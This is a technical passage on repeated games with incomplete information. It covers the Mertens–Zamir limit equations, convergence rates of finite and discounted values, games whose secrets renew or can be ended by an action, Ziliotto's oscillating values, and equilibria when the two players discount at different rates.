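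Suppose chance draws two secrets independently. The row player learns whether the first is a or a′, the column player learns whether the second is b or b′, and the pair determines the payoff matrix. Each player now watches the other's moves for clues. Let p be the probability of a, q the probability of b, and u(p, q) the value of the averaged matrix, which applies when neither player uses their secret.

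The row player can split p to raise u to cav_p u, its concavification in p. The column player, who wants low payoffs, can split q to lower u to vex_q u, the largest convex function of q on or below u. Renault states Aumann and Maschler's theorem that the most the row player can guarantee in all long games is cav_p vex_q u, and the lowest level to which the column player can hold the payoff is vex_q cav_p u. These two levels can differ, and a uniform value exists only if they are equal.

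Mertens and Zamir found a game in which they differ. Each player's secret is equally likely to take either of two values, and the column player has four columns.

| Secrets | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, 1, 1, −1 |
| a and b′ | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| a′ and b | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| a′ and b′ | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

In the averaged matrix, every entry in the top row is p−q or its negative, and every entry in the bottom row is 1−p−q or its negative. The four columns contain all four combinations of signs, so the column player can always make both entries negative or zero. The row player does best with the row that loses less, and

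u(p, q) = −min(|p−q|, |1−p−q|).

At the even priors u is 0. If the row player discloses first and leaves the belief at p ≤ 1/2, the column player can reveal b or b′ completely, which gives u = −p, or reveal nothing, which gives u = −(1/2−p). The row player does best by moving p to 1/4 or 3/4, which limits the loss to 1/4. If the column player discloses first and leaves the belief at q, the row player can move p to q or 1−q, where u is 0. So the row player can guarantee only −1/4, and the column player can hold the payoff down only to 0. Each player gains by disclosing after the other, and in an infinite undiscounted game each can always wait longer.

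### The Mertens–Zamir equations

The T-stage and discounted games still have values, and Mertens and Zamir proved in 1971 that v_T and v_δ converge to the same limit f. It is the only continuous function that satisfies both

f = vex_q max(u, f) and f = cav_p min(u, f).

The second equation implies that wherever u is below f, the row player can split p into beliefs at which u is at least f. The first implies that wherever u is above f, the column player can split q into beliefs at which u is at most f. Where u equals f, neither player needs to reveal anything. If the column player has no secret, there is no q to split, so the first equation becomes f = max(u, f). Then f is at least u, so min(u, f) is u, and the second equation becomes f = cav u.

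In the example, the solution f equals −1/8 whenever p lies between 3/8 and 5/8 and q lies between 1/4 and 3/4, which includes the even priors. At the even priors u = 0 is above f, so the column player should disclose and can move q to 1/4 or 3/4, where u is −1/4. This is below f, so the row player should then disclose and can move p to 3/8 or 5/8. There u is −1/8, which equals f, and both players can stop disclosing.

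In games with secrets on both sides, the limit always exists, but the uniform value may not. A player who wants to secure −1/8 in the example therefore needs to know roughly how long the game is or how patient the players are. Castellon Koltun and colleagues wrongly credit Mertens and Zamir with showing that the limit need not exist in these games.

### How fast the two values converge with two secrets

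Renault's article gives the error as order 1/√T for the T-stage game and order 1−δ for the discounted game. The discounted rate cannot be right, because a game with one secret is a special case, and in Game B at an even prior the gap is about 0.28·√(1−δ). As δ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the gap falls by a factor of 10, from 0.028 to 0.0028, while 1−δ falls by a factor of 100.

The correct order is √(1−δ), which follows from the earlier bound on changes in belief. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (Gensbittel and Renault, 2018) contains the idea, in a sketch of how the row player can defend f against a known column strategy. Before each stage, the row player computes the current q. If u is below f, they draw a private signal that splits p into beliefs at which u is at least f. They then play an optimal action for the averaged matrix.

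By the earlier bound with the roles exchanged, the column player can push the stage payoff below u by at most M times the expected change in q, where M is again half the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs. Since f is convex in q, changes in q cannot lower its expected value, and the row player's splits leave that value unchanged. With stage weights w_t, the total loss is at most M·C(q)·√(Σ_t w_t²), by the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as before. The column player can defend f in the same way, so

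|v_T − f| ≤ M·C/√T and |v_δ − f| ≤ M·C·√((1−δ)/(1+δ)),

where C is the larger of C(p) and C(q). In the example M and C are both 1, so the value at the even priors is within 0.1 of −1/8 for T = 100 and within 0.071 for δ = 0.99.

Shaiderman leaves open whether discounted values move in a predictable direction as players become more patient when both have secrets. Patience can only hurt the informed player when just one has a secret, but when both do, patience weakens the short-run advantage of each.

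### Secrets that renew themselves

A firm's costs or a trader's information may change over time. Suppose that after each stage of Game A the state stays the same with probability ρ and otherwise switches. The informed player sees each new state, and the uninformed player sees only the moves. If ρ = 1, this is the original game. If ρ = 1/2, each state is independent of the last, so learning the current state doesn't help the uninformed player at the next stage. The informed player then uses the secret fully at every stage and earns 1/2.

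For values of ρ in between, a disclosure loses its value gradually. Suppose ρ = 2/3 and the uninformed player is certain of the state. If the informed player reveals nothing more, the uninformed player's probability for that state falls to 2/3 at the next stage, 5/9 at the one after and 14/27 after that. The informed player gains as much from using the secret now as in the original game, but loses less later because the uninformed player's knowledge goes out of date.

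Hörner, Rosenberg and colleagues (2006), in *On a Markov Game with Incomplete Information*, solve the game for ρ between 1/2 and 2/3. The long-run value is

ρ/(4ρ−1),

and the informed player can achieve it by playing as if each stage were the last. (They write p for the persistence, which is ρ here.) Alexandre Marino's independent 2005 proof gives the same formula.

Suppose that state a is the less likely one, with probability θ. The informed player plays Top in state a, and in state b plays Bottom with probability θ/(1−θ) and Top otherwise. This earns θ against either column. Bottom appears with probability θ and reveals state b, so at the next stage state a has probability 1−ρ. After Top, the belief in a rises to θ/(1−θ), and after the possible switch it is

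1−ρ + (2ρ−1)·θ/(1−θ).

This is at least 1/2 whenever θ is at least 1/3. From the second stage on, θ is never below 1−ρ, so the condition holds for every ρ up to 2/3. State b is then the less likely one, with probability ρ − (2ρ−1)·θ/(1−θ). Averaging over both rows, the expected probability of the less likely state at the next stage is

θ(1−ρ) + (1−θ)ρ − (2ρ−1)θ = ρ − (4ρ−2)θ.

The long-run average m of θ must therefore satisfy m = ρ − (4ρ−2)m, and the solution is m = ρ/(4ρ−1).

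The uninformed player can hold the payoff to this level by remembering only the last row. After Top they play Right with probability 2ρ/(4ρ−1), and after Bottom they play Left with that probability. The informed player is in a good position if the current state differs from the one that the last row suggested, and in a bad one otherwise. Count a good position as worth 1/(4ρ−1) more than a bad one:

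- In a good position, the row that matches the state earns 2ρ/(4ρ−1), but the next position is bad with probability ρ. The net gain is ρ/(4ρ−1).
- In a bad position, the matching row earns (2ρ−1)/(4ρ−1), and the next position is good with probability 1−ρ. The net gain is again ρ/(4ρ−1).
- Bluffing earns nothing at that stage. From a bad position it leads to a good one with probability ρ, which is worth ρ/(4ρ−1), and from a good position it only loses.

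So no plan earns more than ρ/(4ρ−1) per stage, apart from one final adjustment of at most 1/(4ρ−1) for the difference between the first and last positions. That adjustment has weight 1/T in the T-stage game and 1−δ in the discounted game. From an even prior, one-stage play earns at least ρ/(4ρ−1) under both criteria. With ρ = 2/3, v_100 and v_δ at δ = 0.99 both lie between 0.4 and 0.406.

### More persistent states

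The uninformed player's rule works for every ρ above 1/2, but above 2/3 its result no longer matches the payoff from one-stage play. The table lists the long-run averages.

| Persistence ρ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2/3 | 0.759 | 0.858 | 0.907 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage play earns | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.288 | 0.246 | 0 |
| The two-column rule concedes at most | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.400 | 0.373 | 0.353 | 0.345 | 0.333 |

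Hörner and colleagues prove that one-stage play is still optimal at ρ ≈ 0.759, so the value there is 0.348. Their proof uses a more elaborate rule, under which the uninformed player keeps track of four beliefs instead of two rows. At ρ ≈ 0.907, one-stage play is no longer optimal, because it earns less than the 0.25 that the informed player can get by ignoring the secret. As ρ approaches 1, the informed player has to treat the secret more and more as they would in the original game.

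If we swap the two states, the rows and the columns at every even-numbered stage, a game with persistence ρ becomes one with persistence 1−ρ, so values of ρ below 1/2 need no separate solution. With ρ = 0 the state alternates, so the initial state determines all later ones and the value is 1/4, as in the original game.

Renault proved in 2006 that a uniform value exists when the state moves among finitely many values with fixed transition probabilities and only one player sees it. In the non-revealing game, the informed player now has to hide only what the current state implies about the distant future. For example, suppose that states a and b turn into each other with probability 1/3 at each stage, while state c is permanent. The informed player must hide whether the state is c, but can act differently in a and b, because knowing which of the two holds now soon does little to predict later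 states. However, the non-revealing game now has many stages, and its value is hard to compute. Even the small game above has no known formula for most ρ above 2/3.

Renewal can also restore a uniform value when both players have secrets. Gensbittel and Renault consider two independent secrets, each of which can eventually pass from any value to any other without a fixed cycle. A player can ignore their own secret until the beliefs are close to their long-run averages, then play an optimal strategy for a much longer finite game, and repeat. Each player can therefore guarantee nearly the same amount in all long games, and the value does not depend on the prior. This plan fails with permanent secrets because waiting does not restore the original beliefs.

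### When patience helps and when it hurts

With a fixed state, v_δ never rises with δ. Shaiderman uses random restarts to extend this to a changing state if the prior is stationary, meaning that the switching leaves it unchanged. In the switching version of Game A, the stationary prior is 1/2.

From other priors, patience can help the informed player. In earlier work that Shaiderman surveys, Ehud Lehrer and Shaiderman proved that certain weighted averages of v_δ over several priors never fall as δ rises. The convex hull of these priors must contain every belief that can occur after one transition, and the weighted average of the priors must be the stationary prior. For example, the priors can be those that put probability 1 on a single state, each weighted by that state's long-run frequency.

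Their argument reverses the one about restarts. Suppose that a referee announces the state before each stage with probability x. Each announcement starts a new run from a known state, and runs last 1/x stages on average, as in a discounted game with δ = 1−x. The informed player can add announcements of their own, so they do at least as well when the referee's announcements are rarer. A larger δ therefore cannot lower the average value from a known starting state.

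In the switching version of Game A, symmetry means that these averages give results for single priors. With ρ = 2/3, v_δ approaches 0.4 as the players become more patient. It rises from 0 if the uninformed player knows the first state, rises from 1/3 if the prior is 2/3, and falls from 1/2 if the prior is 1/2. When the uninformed player knows the first state, an impatient informed player gains nothing from also knowing it, but a patient one can wait for the state to change.

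The rising average and the falling value lie on opposite sides of the limit, so the distance between them bounds the error of both. From any prior, the informed player can ignore the secret for n stages, which costs at most about n(1−δ) times the range of payoffs. Meanwhile the belief approaches the stationary prior, and the remaining distance shrinks exponentially in n. Taking n proportional to log(1/(1−δ)) makes that distance as small as 1−δ. Hence the error is at most of order

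(1−δ)·log(1/(1−δ)).

Shaiderman proves this bound for every prior when the chain has no fixed cycle and every state can lead to every other, but leaves open whether it is the best possible. For a fixed state, the general bound is much weaker, of order √(1−δ). In the switching version of Game A with ρ up to 2/3 and an even prior, the error is at most of order 1−δ, without the logarithm.

### When an action can end the game

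So far, only chance has changed the state. In other games the players' actions can change the situation, as when one side breaks off negotiations. In *Irreversible Games with Incomplete Information*, Laraki (2010) studies games in which both players see the current situation and play never returns to one it has left. One or both players may also have fixed secrets. Laraki proves that v_δ always has a limit in these games, but the limit need not be cav u.

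Sorin had already found an example by changing one rule of Game A. The payoffs are the same, but once the informed player chooses Top, the payoff of that stage repeats forever. If the informed player ignores the secret, the value still approaches p(1−p), so cav u is 1/4 at an even prior. The actual limit is

(1−p)·(1 − e^(−p/(1−p))),

which is 0.316 at an even prior. Unlike in the original game, the uninformed player can no longer respond to a successful Top, which pays 1 forever.

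In state b, Top earns nothing, so the informed player keeps playing Bottom and collects 1 whenever the opponent chooses Right. In state a, Bottom earns nothing, so they wait for a good moment to play Top, hoping that the opponent chooses Left. The uninformed player must guard against both. When a fraction t of the total weight has passed, they can choose Left with probability c/(1−t), for some fixed c, until this reaches 1. A Top in state a then earns at most c/(1−t) on the remaining weight 1−t, so c in total. In state b, the informed player collects 1 − c + c·ln c in total. The expected payoff is at most

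pc + (1−p)(1 − c + c·ln c),

which is smallest at c = e^(−p/(1−p)), where it equals Sorin's formula.

This strategy depends on the stages only through the fraction of weight that has passed, so the bound is the same for v_T and v_δ, but the timing differs. At an even prior, Left becomes certain once 63% of the weight has passed, which happens at about stage 63 of a 100-stage game and at about stage 100 if δ = 0.99.

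If Left, rather than Top, ends the game, the limit is p(1−p), as in the original Game A, so the effect of an irreversible action depends on which player controls it.

### A discounted value with no limit

Mertens conjectured in the 1980s that v_T and v_δ converge to the same limit in every zero-sum repeated game with finitely many states, actions and signals. Ziliotto (2016) disproved this in *Zero-Sum Repeated Games* with a game of seven states and two actions per player. Neither player has a secret. Both see the same signals, actions and payoffs, but are not always sure of the state.

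Play alternates between two phases. In the first, the stage payoff is 0 and only the row player's action matters. In the second, the stage payoff is 1 and only the column player's action matters. Each player wants to leave the phase they control, and can wait or quit at every stage. Quitting usually moves play to the other phase, but it risks making the current payoff continue forever.

Waiting reduces this risk. While the row player waits, each stage brings a good or a bad public signal with equal probability. After n good signals in a row the risk of quitting is 2^(−n), but one bad signal returns it to 1. A run of n good signals takes about 2·2^n stages on average, so bringing the risk down to r takes about 2/r stages. Quitting at risk r sacrifices a fraction r of the future, and the wait uses up a fraction of about 2(1−δ)/r. The total cost

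r + 2(1−δ)/r

is smallest at r = √(2(1−δ)).

The column player faces the same trade-off with fewer options. Their risk falls only after every second good signal, by a factor of four. They can quit at risks of 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, whereas the row player can also quit at 1/2, 1/8 and 1/32.

Let A be the row player's total cost and B the column player's. In each visit to the first phase, a fraction A of the remaining weight ends up with payoff 0, and in each visit to the second, a fraction B ends up with payoff 1. Both fractions are small when the players are patient, so the value is about B/(A+B). If both players can choose the ideal risk, their costs are equal and the value is about 1/2. If only the row player can choose it, the column player has to take a risk twice or half as large. The column player's cost is then 5/4 of the row player's, and the value is about 5/9.

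| Mean length 1/(1−δ) | 128 | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal risk | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/128 |
| Column player's best risk | 1/4 or 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 or 1/64 | 1/64 | 1/64 or 1/256 |
| Value for patient players, about | 5/9 | 1/2 | 5/9 | 1/2 | 5/9 |

Each time the mean length quadruples, the ideal risk halves, and the column player gains or loses the option of taking it. The value therefore keeps moving between 1/2 and 5/9, however close δ is to 1.

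### Making the finite-horizon value oscillate too

When n stages of a T-stage game remain, the game resembles a discounted game with 1−δ = 1/n. Since n falls from T to 1 during play, v_T mixes the discounted values for different degrees of patience. If those values change quickly with patience, the mixing may smooth out their oscillation.

Ziliotto therefore slows the oscillation down. In the modified games, the row player's risk falls only after every r good signals and the column player's only after every 2r, for a whole number r. The discounted value then moves between 1/2 and

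(2^r + 2^(−r)) / (2^r + 2^(−r) + 2),

which is 5/9 for r = 1 and 0.94 for r = 5. To get from one extreme to the other, the mean length must grow by a factor of 4^r, or 1,024 when r = 5. For large r, the discounted value barely changes while the number of remaining stages falls from T to a small fraction of T. By then the game has used up most of its weight, so v_T stays close to the discounted value with δ = 1−1/T. Ziliotto proves that for all large enough r, neither v_T nor v_δ converges.

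### What the fixed state rules out

The oscillation can also occur with one-sided information. In another of Ziliotto's examples, which has five states, one player always sees the state, the other never does, and both see all actions. The basic model has the same information structure, but here the actions can change the state, and v_δ again has no limit.

In the basic model, the state is fixed and v_δ cannot oscillate. It never rises with δ and never falls below cav u, so it must converge as δ approaches 1. Waiting also cannot improve the odds of a later move that changes the state, because no such move exists. In Ziliotto's game, the best waiting time depends on δ, and the players' options suit some values of δ better than others.

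Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that v_δ converges even when the state changes, provided both players see the state and there are finitely many states and actions. With infinitely many actions, the limit can fail to exist even if both players see the state. In Ziliotto's example, the row player can choose any risk between 0 and 1 but the column player can choose only 0 and the powers of 1/4, and v_δ again moves between 1/2 and 5/9. Castellon Koltun and colleagues report that Gensbittel, Oliu-Barton and Xavier Venel proved in 2014 that the limit exists if the better informed player controls how the state changes.

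## When the two players discount at different rates

In every version so far, both players used the same stage weights, so whatever one gained over the whole game the other lost. If the informed player instead discounts with δ_1 and the uninformed player with a different factor δ_2, each stage is still zero-sum, but the repeated game is not, because the players weight the stages differently.

### Lending and repaying

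Suppose a game has two stages, and a patient player values second-stage payoffs at 0.9 of first-stage payoffs while an impatient player values them at 0.5. If the patient player gives the impatient player 1 in the first stage and gets 1.5 back in the second, the patient player gains −1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.35 and the impatient player gains 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25. Any repayment between about 1.11 and 2 leaves both better off. With a common discount factor δ, the gains would be −1 + 1.5δ and 1 − 1.5δ, which add up to zero, so the players could not both gain.

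When payoffs are averaged over T stages, the players cannot both gain by trading payoffs across stages. Every stage has weight 1/T for both, so if one player lends 1 and is later repaid 1.5, the lender gains exactly what the borrower loses. With unequal discounting, both can gain, and a longer horizon allows more such trades. If the lender's discount factor is 0.9 and the borrower's is 0.5, both gain when a loan of 1 at the first stage is repaid at the third with any amount between 1.23 and 4. Chen and Fujishige (2013) prove in *On the feasible payoff set of two-player repeated games with unequal discounting* that the set of feasible payoffs generically expands as the horizon grows. People seem to find such trades. In the laboratory coordination games of *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, the more impatient players got the higher payoffs first.

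Even when a trade is feasible, the borrower needs a reason to repay. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, show that many feasible trades cannot be sustained in any equilibrium, however patient the players are. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

When both players know the state, a zero-sum stage game allows no trade at all. Subtract the value of the stage game from every payoff, so that each player can guarantee 0. Let U_t and V_t be the two players' expected discounted sums from stage t on, which in equilibrium cannot be negative. The stage payoff enters one sum with a plus and the other with a minus, so it cancels:

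U_t + V_t = δ_1·U_(t+1) + δ_2·V_(t+1).

If δ is the larger discount factor, any positive joint gain would have to grow by a factor of at least 1/δ from each stage to the next, because each repayment would need the promise of a larger loan to follow. At δ = 0.99, the gain would at least double every 69 stages. But bounded payoffs keep the discounted sums bounded, so the joint gain must be zero from the start.

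### When the zero-sum result survives

Lehrer and Yariv (1999), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, give sufficient conditions, which depend on the players' relative patience in the limit, for equilibrium payoffs to approach the zero-sum result. They also give examples outside these conditions where "cooperative" equilibria have payoffs that stay away from it. Cripps and Thomas (2000), in *Some Asymptotic Results in Discounted Repeated Games of One-Sided Incomplete Information*, report that payoffs converge to those without discounting if both players become infinitely and equally patient, but can fail to converge if the informed player is infinitely more patient than the uninformed one.

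Sorin's identity, which earlier showed that v_δ never rises with δ, explains the division. Let δ_1 be at least δ_2, and let A_s be the total payoff from stage s on, discounted with δ_2. The informed player's payoff is then a weighted average of A_1, A_2, A_3 and so on, in which A_1 has weight

c = (1−δ_1)/(1−δ_2).

In equilibrium, the uninformed player can compute the belief and could switch at any stage to an optimal strategy for the δ_2-game at that belief. So the expected value of A_s is at most the expected value of v_δ2 at the belief before stage s, which is at most v_δ2(p) because v_δ2 is concave. The informed player, for their part, can guarantee v_δ1(p). Hence

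v_δ1(p) ≤ informed player's payoff ≤ v_δ2(p),

and both ends approach cav u(p) as the players become patient. An informed player who is at least as patient as the opponent therefore gets about cav u, however large the difference in patience.

The uninformed player's average payment is A_1, and c may be tiny, so the same averaging pins it down less firmly:

v_δ2(p) − A_1 ≤ (v_δ2(p) − v_δ1(p)) / c.

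In Game B with an even prior, δ_1 = 0.99 and δ_2 = 0.98, the informed player gets between 0.028 and 0.040, and the uninformed player loses between about 0.016 and 0.040. As long as c stays away from zero, the right-hand side vanishes and both payoffs converge. The right-hand side can vanish even when c goes to zero, provided (1−δ_2)^(3/2) becomes small compared with 1−δ_1, because the gap v_δ2 − cav u is at most of order √(1−δ_2) in every game of this kind.

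This argument fails if the uninformed player is more patient. The informed player's later payoffs then need only match cav u at the later beliefs, and cav u may be lower there than at the prior.

### A loan in Game B

Beyond that threshold, Game B has equilibria that are nothing like the zero-sum result. Let the prior be even, with 1−δ_2 = 0.0001 and 1−δ_1 = 0.00000001, so that the mean lengths are ten thousand and a hundred million stages. The players follow a fixed plan:

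1. For the first 40,000 stages the informed player plays Bottom and the uninformed player Left. The uninformed player receives 3 per stage in state a and 2 in state b.
2. After that, the uninformed player stays with Left. The informed player alternates Top and Bottom, whose payoffs cancel, and adds one extra Top after every 1,000 such pairs. That extra Top repays 3 or 2.

The informed player plays the same rows in both states, so the uninformed player's belief never changes. The first phase carries about 98% of the uninformed player's discount weight, and that player earns about 2.45 per stage on average. The phase carries only 0.04% of the informed player's weight, so it lowers that player's payoff by 0.0012 in state a and 0.0008 in state b. The repayments raise it by 0.0015 and 0.0010, leaving the informed player slightly ahead in both states. In the zero-sum game, with either discount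 factor, the uninformed player would have lost a little instead of earning 2.45.

The secret enforces the loan. If the uninformed player ever switches to Right to avoid a repayment, the informed player starts using the secret with the optimal strategy for the δ_2-game, which costs the opponent about 0.0028 per stage. Repaying costs at most 0.0015, and a single switch to Right saves only 4 × 0.0001 = 0.0004. If the informed player departs from the plan, the uninformed player turns to Kohlberg's strategy, with stages weighted by δ_1, and holds the payoff in each state to at most 0.00007. That is less than the plan yields. (Equilibrium in this sense does not ask whether the players would want to carry out these threats.)

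If the state were known, the threat would have no effect, since v_δ2 would equal the value of the stage game. Here the uninformed player will agree to repay up to about v_δ2 − cav u per stage, roughly 0.28·√(1−δ_2), so the informed player must be patient enough to collect the loan in small instalments. If 1−δ_1 equals (1−δ_2)² and both go to zero, under such plans the informed player's payoff tends to 0 and the uninformed player's to 2.5, the most the matrices allow. These plans work whenever 1−δ_1 is small enough compared with (1−δ_2)^(3/2), so no exponent larger than 3/2 would make the condition above sufficient in every game.

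### An uninformed player who never becomes patient

Another limit keeps the uninformed player's patience fixed while the informed player's grows. Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, studies the extreme case δ_2 = 0, in which a new uninformed player arrives at every stage, cares only about that stage, and sees all earlier moves. An example is a dealer who trades an asset with one short-lived investor after another and knows more about it than they do. Waizmann credits Jean-Pierre Beaud and Sylvain Sorin, who treated the same question in 2000, though he learnt of their work only after finishing the paper.

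The bounds of the last subsections are of little use here. At δ_2 = 0 the upper bound is the one-stage value v_1, which is 1/2 in Game A at an even prior. Waizmann also says that Lehrer and Yariv's bounds apply to short-lived players but are trivial for them. Still, the informed player's long-run payoff is exactly cav u when everyone sees the rows and columns, and Waizmann shows that the equilibrium payoffs of the discounted and T-stage games converge to it.

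The recursion gives the exact payoffs as well as the limit. In the recursion, a long-lived opponent who knows the informed player's plan picks the best column for the current stage, which a short-lived player does anyway. Against short-lived opponents, then, no plan can earn more than v_δ1(p) in the discounted game or v_T(p) in the T-stage game. The informed player can guarantee these amounts, so they remain the exact equilibrium payoffs. The 2.45 in Game B is no longer attainable because a short-lived player who received the loan would be gone before it could be repaid.

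The result changes when observing the row lowers the uninformed player's payoff. Waizmann adds a third column to Game A that gives the informed player a payoff of 2 in every row and state, and the uninformed player learns the row only by choosing that column. A patient uninformed player chooses it occasionally, and the long-run value is still p(1−p). A short-lived uninformed player never chooses it, since only later players would benefit. The informed player can therefore use its information fully at every stage without revealing it, and gets min(p, 1−p), which is 1/2 instead of 1/4 at the even prior.

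The equilibrium may also no longer be unique. For example, if we add a third row that pays 1/3 against Left and Middle and −2 against the checking column in both states, then at the even prior the game has one equilibrium with payoff 1/2, in which nobody checks, and another with payoff 2/7. In the second, the informed player uses the new row with probability 3/7, which makes checking as good as any other column. The short-lived players therefore sometimes check, and the informed player can no longer use the secret without loss. With a long-lived opponent the value is 2/7.

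The result depends on whether the uninformed player's own column affects what they learn about the row. If it does not, Waizmann proves that cav u holds again, even when the signals are coarse. The proof requires later players to know their predecessors' columns. Suppose that in Game A the only public signal is whether the row and the column lie on the same diagonal, Top with Left or Bottom with Right. If later players know the column, they can work out the row, and the long-run payoff is 1/4. If they do not know it and their predecessors chose Left and Right with equal probability, they learn nothing about the row, and Waizmann finds an equilibrium with payoff 1/2.

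The reverse case, with short-lived informed players and one long-lived uninformed player, is much worse for the informed side. In Game A, the uninformed player can open with an even lottery over the columns. The first informed player then does best by playing Top in state a and Bottom in state b, and has no reason to bluff because they receive no later payoffs. This choice reveals the state, and the informed side earns nothing from the second stage on.

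### Stage games that are not zero-sum

The same question arises in reputation models, where the players' interests only partly conflict. Each player knows their own payoffs, but the uninformed player is unsure of the other's. Cripps and Thomas hold δ_2 fixed and let δ_1 approach 1. For any prior that gives every type some probability, the informed player's payoffs must then be close to those of an equilibrium in which their type is revealed at the start. So even a small doubt about the informed player's type can change the set of equilibrium payoffs abruptly. This happens because an uninformed player who does worse against the true type than they could guarantee must be expecting another type's behavior, and they can be badly wrong only a bounded number of times. That bound does not depend on δ_1, so a very patient informed player gives the learning phase almost no weight. With equal discount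 factors, payoffs during the learning phase still matter, and the abrupt change disappears. As the doubt shrinks and patience grows, nearly every payoff pair that is feasible without the doubt and gives each player strictly more than they can guarantee is again an equilibrium payoff.

*Repeated games with incomplete information and discounting* (Pęski, 2014) describes the whole set of equilibrium payoffs for patient players with equal discount factors. Under a condition that almost all games with one-sided information meet, equilibria that reveal information only finitely many times come arbitrarily close to every payoff in this set. Without discounting, a single revelation at the first stage is enough, and the set is typically smaller, because payoffs in the early stages carry no weight and so cannot compensate players. Lecture notes from Northwestern University (2021) still listed as open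 the case where one player is not very patient.
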